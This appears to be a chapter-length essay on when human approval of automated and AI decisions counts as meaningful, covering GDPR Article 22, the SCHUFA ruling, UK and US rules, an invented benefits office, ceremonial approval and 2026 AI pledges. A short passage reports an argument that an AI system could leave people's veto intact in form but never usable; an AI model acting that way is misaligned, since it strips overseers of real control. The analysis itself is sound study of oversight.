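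If the council always follows the adviser's recommendation to approve, an unelected adviser holds the power that the council seems to have, even if its advice is good. One way to limit this is to ask the adviser for objections instead of a verdict. It could give the council the five strongest reasons to refuse the budget, an estimate of what each would cost to fix, and the name of somebody who would lose from each change. The council would then have to decide which reasons matter. An auditor could also plant errors in the draft from time to time to check whether the adviser still catches them.

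## How the law tells a real decision from a token gesture

European law has a test for tokenism, because it treats a decision about a person differently if no human really took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally let the person give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

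Under official guidelines on Article 22, an organisation cannot stop a decision from being "solely" automated just by giving an employee an approve button. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decisions still count as solely automated. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the reviewer's task as weighing up and interpreting the recommendation.

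The best-known recent case involved no human review at all, so it did not test any of this. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." As Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the GDPR does not forbid companies to score or deactivate drivers, so Uber could presumably have kept the same minimum rating if a person had properly reviewed each case. The case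 would have been harder for the regulator if a reviewer had spent four seconds on each driver.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a less obvious case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

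The court disagreed. It reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically. It also reasoned that the score affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". So if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the company that produced it.

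The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If they had treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The ruling therefore makes the drafter answerable as well as the approver.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Another court could hear evidence that a bank often lends to people with low scores. The argument about a gap also fits three parties (a scorer, a lender and an applicant) better than a single office that runs its own AI system and employs the person who approves the results. The guidelines on token gestures matter more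 in such an office.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or characteristics.

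The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

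The Act does not define "meaningful". The regulator's draft guidance of March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five things the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
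- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The human must meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The review must also come before the decision affects anyone, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning.

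The guidance was still not final on 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) called the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is to follow. The ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for that code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that its guidance left a "massive loophole" for a human who presses a button while the machine makes all the meaningful decisions. In theory, the five criteria close this loophole, since pressing a button meets few of them. But the organisation itself usually judges first whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved, and it has a reason to be generous. The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that many organisations are. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated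 decision making guidance*, many employers described their hiring tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement.

The government can also change the test. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare whether human involvement in particular kinds of case is meaningful. This power could close loopholes quickly, but it could also let a government that runs such systems declare its own approvals meaningful.

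The same Act already contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. Giving someone an approve button would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of this category, even if that person read nothing before pressing it.

### California, the AI Act and other American states

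California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Without such a reviewer, people can generally opt out of the automated decision, though not if, for example, they have a right of appeal to a human.

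Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not define when a decision is automated. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare benefits.

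In other American states, the rules vary by sector. Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) surveys state laws and bills and sorts them into four groups. The weakest only require some human review. A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, while a Kentucky law makes review of public bodies' decisions depend on the risk. A second group would give workers control of the tool, including a right to "reject, modify, and override" its output.

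A third group would give more weight to the human's own judgement. California's bill SB 947, for example, would require an employer to compile its own evidence about a worker before following an algorithm's recommendation to fire them. The fourth group reserves some decisions for humans. A Texas law, for instance, prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

Khan warns that some bills would exempt a business from disclosing that it used AI if a human had reviewed the result, so even a cursory look "can become an escape clause". The table uses the most demanding American examples, several of which were still bills in August 2026.

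| | EU: Article 22 and guidelines | UK: 2025 Act and ICO guidance | California privacy rules | EU: AI Act | Other US rules and bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Required | Required | Required | Required | Right to "reject, modify, and override" in several bills |
| Competence | Required | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Ability to interpret and use the output | Competence and training | A physician must review denials of healthcare in Washington |
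| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output | The reviewer's own evidence, in California's SB 947 |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision applies | No minimum | No minimum | None that Khan describes |
| Independence | Not specified | No penalty for overriding, in 2019 guidance | Not specified | Awareness of automation bias | Ban on metrics that push workers to accept, in an early version of one California bill |
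| Right of the affected person to be heard | If the decision is solely automated | If the decision is solely automated | Opt-out or appeal if no human is sufficiently involved | A right to an explanation, but not to a hearing | None that Khan describes |

All these regimes require reviewers to have authority, and most require competence. But they give little attention to whether reviewers have enough time and are free to refuse, which studies of reviewers found to be very important in practice. The entry on penalties comes from the ICO's earlier advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, as described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

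### A caseworker and a benefit suspension

*Example: the benefits office*

*An invented benefits office has an AI system that compares claims with bank and employment records. When it concludes that somebody no longer qualifies, it proposes suspending their payments. The suspension takes effect only if a caseworker approves it. Each caseworker receives 80 proposals in a seven-hour day. One concerns a woman who has begun to receive £400 a month from another account. The system treats this as undeclared wages, but in fact her brother is repaying a loan.*

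Suppose the caseworker's screen shows only the woman's name, a risk score of 87 and two buttons. The caseworker approves the proposal without considering the bank record or anything else behind the score. Under the EU guidelines and the ICO's draft, the decision is solely automated, even though the office's staff have full authority to reject a proposal.

In the EU, the office could lawfully stop the payments this way only if a law authorised automated suspensions and protected claimants. In the UK, the suspension could be lawful as long as the office told the woman about it and let her make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest it. If the office had used her health records, it would also have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data.

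These safeguards may help her only after the money has stopped, and a right to contest a suspension is less useful to someone whose rent is due within days. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) also acknowledges that people in financially precarious situations may be less able to understand or challenge decisions.

Now suppose the caseworker can open the bank record, sees that the sender has the woman's surname, and calls her. She explains the loan, and the caseworker rejects the proposal. This is meaningful involvement by any of the tests. But 80 proposals in seven hours leave just over five minutes for each, so a caseworker who makes many such calls will not finish. Any unreviewed suspensions that take effect at midnight are solely automated, however careful the caseworker was with the others. If the office reviews one proposal in twenty and lets the other nineteen through, those nineteen are also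 solely automated.

The woman might also fail to answer the phone. If the caseworker then reads the file, reasonably concludes that the money is wages and approves the suspension, a human has made the decision. It is wrong, but the Act's four safeguards no longer apply, because they cover only solely automated decisions. A better review process can therefore leave her with fewer rights under this law. *Humans in the lead*, a 2026 report on London's local authorities by LOTI, a public-sector technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes human review as both a factor in whether the special rules apply and a duty under data protection law. The report adds that other laws often require review and transparency anyway. The woman could still use the ordinary appeals against benefit decisions.

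A rule like California's SB 947 would help her more if it covered benefits, because the caseworker would have to gather evidence that did not come from the AI system and could start by asking who sent the money. California's privacy rules would not apply because they bind businesses, not public offices. The AI Act classifies as high-risk any system that helps decide whether to withdraw public benefits. The system's maker would have to let the caseworker interpret and override its proposals, but the caseworker would have no duty to call anyone.

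The SCHUFA ruling would matter if an outside company supplied the proposals. If caseworkers then suspended payments in almost all the cases the company flagged, its proposal might itself count as the decision, and the woman could ask the company to explain it.

Proving any of this would be hard, because a high approval rate is not enough. The ICO's 2019 advice sensibly combined routine agreement with the system and reviewers' inability to show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. A log of which documents the caseworker opened would be some evidence, and results from tests with planted errors would be better. An office that keeps neither can still say that its caseworkers decide, and a claimant would struggle to show otherwise.

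### What the tests leave out

Suppose the benefits office fixes all of this by giving caseworkers half an hour for each proposal, training them well and never penalising a refusal. Then the ministry decides that regular gifts from relatives count as income. A man whose sister sends him £150 a month for food now loses part of his benefit. The caseworker calls him and finds out what the money is for, but still has to approve the cut. The office has passed every test, but the caseworker's review has made no difference to the man.

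This process gives claimants little power by Arnstein's measure. The tests are about whether one official really decided one case. They do not cover who wrote the rule about gifts, who chose which payments the AI system would flag, whether claimants had any part in either choice, or whom the caseworker answers to. The office, not the claimants, hired the caseworker and can set a savings target. Claimants receive information and may make representations, which Arnstein placed on the tokenism rungs. A successful appeal gives a claimant real power over the result, but only in their own case and under the existing rule.

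The legal test is whether a human was involved at the end of the process, although people who wanted a share of power would start with the system's design. The ICO excludes design work, and it is right that an engineer who built the system two years ago has not reviewed this woman's claim. But whoever chose the threshold for an "unexplained" payment affected thousands of claims at once, which is why Laux's proposal counts the people who set thresholds as overseers.

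The tests also apply only to decisions about individuals. If the invented town's budget closes a library that thousands of people use, that is not legally a decision about any one of them. The residents' council therefore could not use these rules to get more time or an accountant, and nobody could use them to have the council's approval declared a token gesture.

The law leaves small openings for collective influence. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it begins high-risk processing of personal data, and to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This is consultation, but the words "where appropriate" create a large exception. The 1970 Philadelphia ruling went further by requiring negotiation as well.

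### Individual rights and political power

A data protection lawyer could fairly reply that nobody designed these safeguards to share political power. The CJEU said Article 22 is meant to protect individuals against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. Criticising it for not giving claimants a say in welfare policy is a little like criticising the right to a fair trial for not letting defendants write the criminal law. Claimants can vote for the legislature that makes the rules, and if the rules are harsh, the way to change them is through politics.

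Another argument for keeping the two apart is that an unpopular minority may be safer with individual rights than with a share of power. A panel of local residents that fully controlled the benefits office might treat claimants more harshly than the ministry did. Citizen control also would not correct the office's mistake if it had wrongly accused a woman of hiding wages. She would need a careful review that checked her bank record, which might correct it whatever the panel thought of people like her.

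Individual rights can also give a group some leverage. The French Uber drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Rijo calculates that their complaint has led to well over a billion euros in fines, including earlier penalties over drivers' data that Uber is also contesting. The complaint could cost Uber a great deal of money, but it did not give the drivers any say over which rating is too low.

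This reply defends the laws well, but it does not help a minister who cites them as evidence that people control the system. A benefits office that meets the criteria can truthfully tell the woman that a competent official considered her case and could have decided otherwise, but meeting them does not give claimants a part in deciding how the office will judge them. For that they would need different rights, such as seats on the body that approves the system's criteria, with enough votes to block a change.

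## Ceremonial approval: the case for and against a dignified human role

The British monarch's approval of new laws would fail most tests of meaningful human involvement. A bill that has passed both Houses of Parliament still needs royal assent to become law. But according to UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent*, refusals no longer happen, and the last one was in 1708.

A ceremonial approval is one that the rules require and nobody ever withholds. The residents' council in the invented town could end up giving one if the AI system's budgets were good enough for long enough. Some residents would then propose abolishing the vote as a waste of time. Others would want to keep it, and they would have a case, since Britain has kept royal assent as a ceremony for three centuries.

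### Bagehot and the two kinds of institution

The journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic account of what a ceremonial office is for in *The English Constitution* (1867). He divided British institutions into "dignified" parts, chiefly the Queen and the House of Lords, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, the cabinet and the House of Commons, which govern. He thought the dignified parts were useful because a government must win people's loyalty before it can draw on that loyalty, and a monarch wins it better than a committee of ministers.

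Walter Bagehot wrote that the Queen had no veto and would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. She still had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. These rights amount to consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even though the person consulted is the monarch.

Bagehot also described the monarchy as a disguise, which "enables our real rulers to change without heedless people knowing it". Power had passed from the crown to the cabinet over several generations while the ceremony stayed much the same. He considered this an advantage because it kept the country calm. In the town, power could pass from the mayor to the AI system in the same way while the council kept approving budgets, and residents might stay calm too.

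British voters lose little from the monarch's empty approval because they can vote out the MPs who pass the laws and the government that proposes most of them. The town is in the same position if an elected mayor studies the AI system's drafts, changes its instructions and can lose office over the results. Residents would then have a way to change the budget even if the council were purely ornamental. But if the mayor no longer does any of this, the council's vote is the last human act in the process, and making it ceremonial would leave the town's government with a dignified part but no humans in the efficient part.

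### Rubber stamps with some influence

An influential body can easily look ceremonial, because a drafter who expects a refusal may change the draft to avoid it. Research on parliaments in authoritarian states has found other kinds of influence that do not appear in the votes.

China's National People's Congress is the usual example of a rubber-stamp parliament. In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), the political scientist Rory Truex compared companies whose chief executives had seats with similar companies whose chief executives did not. A seat added 3 to 4 percentage points to a company's operating profit margin in a given year, mainly because of the reputation it brought. This benefits the deputy but may do nothing for the people the deputy represents. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Truex found that deputies do pass on citizens' complaints about everyday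 matters but stay away from political reform, a pattern he called "representation within bounds".

Ben Noble's *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020) examines why government bills in Russia's State Duma often change between introduction and the final vote, even though the parliament is obedient. Noble argues that many of the changes come from disputes inside the government. Officials who dislike another ministry's bill use the parliamentary stage to amend it. The deputies' formal approval matters in such cases because it creates a delay and a procedure that these officials can use.

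Similarly, if the town's AI system cuts the parks department's money, the department's head might use the weeks before the council's vote to get it back. The council would then have helped to change the budget without refusing anything. But the parks department would have most of the influence, and nobody would have any if the rules barred changes to the finished draft. Before calling the council's vote ceremonial, people should compare the first draft with the final one and ask who wanted the changes.

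Suppose a review finds that the council approves every draft, that nobody changes a figure because of the vote, and that the system would have written the same budget without it. There are still four arguments for keeping the vote.

### A power for emergencies

The council may approve forty good budgets in a row and still be able to refuse the forty-first, when the system has gone badly wrong. This argument treats the vote as a reserve power, and it has four premises:

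1. The council will recognise the emergency.
2. Its members will dare to break with custom.
3. Everybody who carries out the budget will respect the refusal.
4. The town will have something else to run on.

A long record of good budgets makes the first premise less likely to hold. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much they have independent reason to. Each satisfactory result increases their reliance, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. People may first notice the gap in a high-stakes case, when the town would need its reserve power.

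The refusal of 1708 worked as an emergency brake, but Queen Anne was following her ministers' advice. WordDisk's *Scottish Militia Bill* recounts that Parliament had passed a bill to set up a militia in Scotland when news came that a French fleet was on its way there with supporters of the exiled Stuart dynasty. The ministers began to fear that the militia would be disloyal and advised her to refuse assent. A council that depends on the AI system for its information might likewise refuse a budget only if the system recommended doing so.

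Later heads of state who refused approval on their own initiative failed to block the laws. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused, for reasons of conscience, to sign a law legalising abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and brought the law into force themselves, and parliament restored his powers within days. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced that he would not approve a law on euthanasia. Parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

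Australia's governor-general, Sir John Kerr, was more successful in 1975, when the upper house was blocking the government's budget. Kerr dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, which no governor-general had done before. He appointed the leader of the opposition on condition that an election be held, and the new prime minister won it a month later. Many Australians were furious with Kerr, but the decision stood. So a power can survive long disuse. It probably helped that Kerr had another government ready to take over and that voters could soon settle the matter, whereas the two monarchs stood alone against an elected parliament.

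The town could improve its chances by rehearsing. Every few years, the council might refuse a draft as an exercise and have the town run for a month on a budget that people wrote. This would test the third and fourth premises when a failure would only be embarrassing. It would also be inconvenient, and a mayor looking for savings would be tempted to cancel it.

Rehearsals might not be enough against a system with its own reasons to avoid refusal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI system that treats its goal as settled could have an incentive to leave people with a veto "preserved in form but never exercisable in force", without harming anyone.

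### Somebody to answer for the decision

The second argument is that a machine cannot apologise or resign, so a person's name should be on every important decision. People with a complaint then know whom to approach, and the person who signs has a reason to be careful.

Royal assent is a poor model for ceremonial approval of AI-made decisions, because nobody blames the monarch for a bad law. Ministers answer for it in Parliament. Constitutional monarchies deliberately separate the ceremonial signature from responsibility, on the sensible ground that a person who cannot refuse should not take the blame. Human approvers of AI-made decisions, by contrast, often become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they did not control. Blaming them does little good, because they could not have prevented the mistake, and whoever could have prevented it has less reason to do so next time.

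Lawmakers can encourage ceremonial approval. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) discusses the AI Liability Directive, a since-withdrawn EU proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI systems. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without giving details. A person's signature might then have protected the company when it should have made somebody answerable.

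A more modest version of the argument still holds. The town could appoint someone to answer residents' questions about the budget. If a library closed, this person would find out why, tell the people who used it, and take their objections to someone who can change the system's instructions. The person would need access to the records and a mayor who will listen, but not a veto. The town should also make clear that this person explains the decision but did not make it.

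Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reviewers of high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words. A council member who had to write three sentences on why the library should close would at least find out whether she knew the reasons. But she probably has an AI assistant too, and it could write those sentences without her opening the draft.

### The standing of human beings

Some people would keep the vote even if it never prevented a mistake or made anyone accountable. They think it is degrading for a machine to rule over people, and that requiring human approval expresses the right relationship between the two, in which the machine can propose a decision but must wait for people to approve it.

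Symbols can express respect without giving anyone power. When a town ends its budget season with a public reading and a vote of the residents' council, the ceremony may remind everyone, including the engineers, that the town belongs to its residents. Having to present the budget to a room of residents might also make the engineers think about them a little more. This argument assumes that the vote can still express respect when everyone knows the result in advance, which is disputed.

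A lot depends on whether the town admits that the vote is a ceremony. The UK Parliament states on its website that royal assent is a formality, so nobody who looks it up is deceived. By contrast, the advisory committees that Arnstein put on rung 1 were supposed to protect black residents' rights. If the town tells council members that their judgement matters, they will give up evenings to read several hundred figures that nobody will let them change. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and wasting people's time like this hardly seems respectful. If the town openly calls the vote a ceremony, it can take ten minutes of their time without insulting them.

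Bagehot might have doubted that an honest ceremony would work, since he thought the monarchy depended on mystery and warned against letting "daylight upon magic". Modern Britain is some evidence against him, because the monarchy has survived the glossary entry. But his theory raises a more awkward problem, which is that the dignified parts of a constitution win loyalty for the efficient parts to use. If a human ceremony makes residents feel loyal to their town, and the AI system decides what the town does, the ceremony wins obedience for the system. Even if the ceremony honours human beings, it may make them less likely to ask who wrote the system's instructions.

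### An office that could grow

The fourth argument for keeping the council is that residents may later want more control. The council has no power now, but it is easier to give new powers to an existing body than to create one.

An advisory body can gain real power, as the European Parliament did. In the 1950s it was an assembly of national politicians who could only give opinions on most laws. It gained direct elections in 1979, and the next year the European Court of Justice struck down a regulation because national governments had not waited for the assembly's opinion. Today it can block most EU laws. Its rise from Arnstein's consultation rung to well within her category of citizen power took about forty years.

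The House of Lords, one of Bagehot's dignified parts, lost a formal power by using it. By long custom the Lords did not reject budgets, but in 1909 they rejected one that raised taxes on land and high incomes. After two general elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 removed their veto over money bills and left them able only to delay most other bills.

The European Parliament and the House of Lords differed most in whom they represented. Voters have elected the European Parliament directly since 1979, and governments wanted the EU to look more democratic. Most members of the Lords had inherited their seats. The town's ceremonial council is therefore more likely to gain power if it keeps its elections, its right to see the records and at least one staff member who understands budgets than if it only signs decisions.

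Arnstein's objection to participation without power applies most directly here. She wrote that it "maintains the status quo", because powerholders can point to it when somebody asks for more. In almost all the Model Cities programmes where residents did share power, they had begun by making angry demands. Residents who already have a council with a dignified chamber and an annual vote may not be angry enough to make such demands. The argument for keeping the office and the objection to it are both predictions about what people will do later that neither side can prove in advance.

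The town's charter could give the council the right to amend the budget after five years unless voters decide otherwise. If the mayor says the council's role is being kept so that it can be strengthened later but refuses to name a date, residents may reasonably doubt it.

### "Humanwashing" and "fictional human oversight"

Arnstein was writing about residents' committees, but two papers from 2026 make related charges against human oversight of AI. Wilson and colleagues define "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Writers and companies humanwash an AI system when they use phrases about human involvement to make it look as good as possible and leave out the uncomfortable facts.

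They object in particular to "human in the loop". The phrase made sense in early work on remote-controlled machines, where sensors sent information to a human and the human's commands went back to the machine. In an ordinary decision system, information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but the decision does not routinely return to where the information came from. In everyday use, a colleague who keeps you in the loop tells you what is going on and doesn't normally expect you to do anything about it. A company can therefore use the phrase to promise human control while only keeping the human informed.

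Kasneci and Kasneci list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI systems. An organisation still has reviewers, but they can no longer properly check the machine because they lack time, evidence or authority. Kasneci and Kasneci's main concern is that, unlike an ordinary error, fictional oversight weakens the people who would notice mistakes, so later errors last longer. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is.

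These charges are fair against approvals that organisations present as real, but much weaker against an open ceremony. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on a decision and whether there is evidence for it, and to suspect humanwashing if no effect is evident. Royal assent would fail this test, although Parliament hides nothing about it. Humanwashing comes from what people claim about the ceremony, and an organisation could avoid it by telling the public, wherever it mentions the human approver, how many decisions that person changed last year.

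In the same paper, Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance on decision tasks and gained on creative ones. Where the AI was better than the human, adding the human made the results worse. An organisation that trusts these averages could conclude that approval should be ceremonial, with the human signing everything, because the decisions would be as accurate as the AI's alone and still carry a human name.

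For tasks like reading X-rays, the organisation may be right to want no human intervention, but it should say so and stop requiring a signature. The finding matters less for the town's budget, because much of the budget has no right answer that researchers could use to score the council. An active council might make the budget less tidy but closer to what residents want.

### The pledges of November 2026

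Governments use the same language about AI as a whole. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. The others are that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

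Burnham's first guardrail is better than a promise of a human in the loop, because it includes noticing a problem as well as being able to act on it. He also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which at least gives the humans a constituency. But the things his own government undertook to do are more modest:

- put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and seek a "Manchester Compact" there
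- set up a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair
- have its AI Security Institute publish details of new international standards for discussion
- offer the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies.

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, but the announcement does not give any named person or body the right to stop an AI system, or cover what would happen if a company ignored an order to stop. It may be too early to expect this of a government that is opening negotiations. The government also cannot guarantee control with safety methods that its own experts do not trust. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

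The American pledge on military AI came out of President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview, in which his wording shifts. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

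The last version is the narrowest, because one person could approve the start of a campaign and leave thousands of later targeting choices to software. "Involved" is also a weak word, since a purely ceremonial approver would count as involved. In 2024 the two countries reached a firmer understanding that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. The same newspaper reports that the American military used AI more in the war on Iran than in any earlier war, including a system called Maven that analyses data and recommends possible operations. An officer who accepted every one of Maven's recommendations would still count as involved in each operation.

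It is not certain that both sides made the pledge. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An opinion article, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), adds that both countries had refused in February to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others accepted.

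Vague promises can still be useful. President Macron's "without filter" was useful to the French citizens, and Burnham's critics can now hold him to his promise. It is harder to hold China to a promise that only the other party has described, in an interview, because China can say it never agreed to those words.

The AI Security Institute's standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, may make the British pledge more specific. They could state who may halt an AI system, on what evidence, and whether the system stays off while the company objects.
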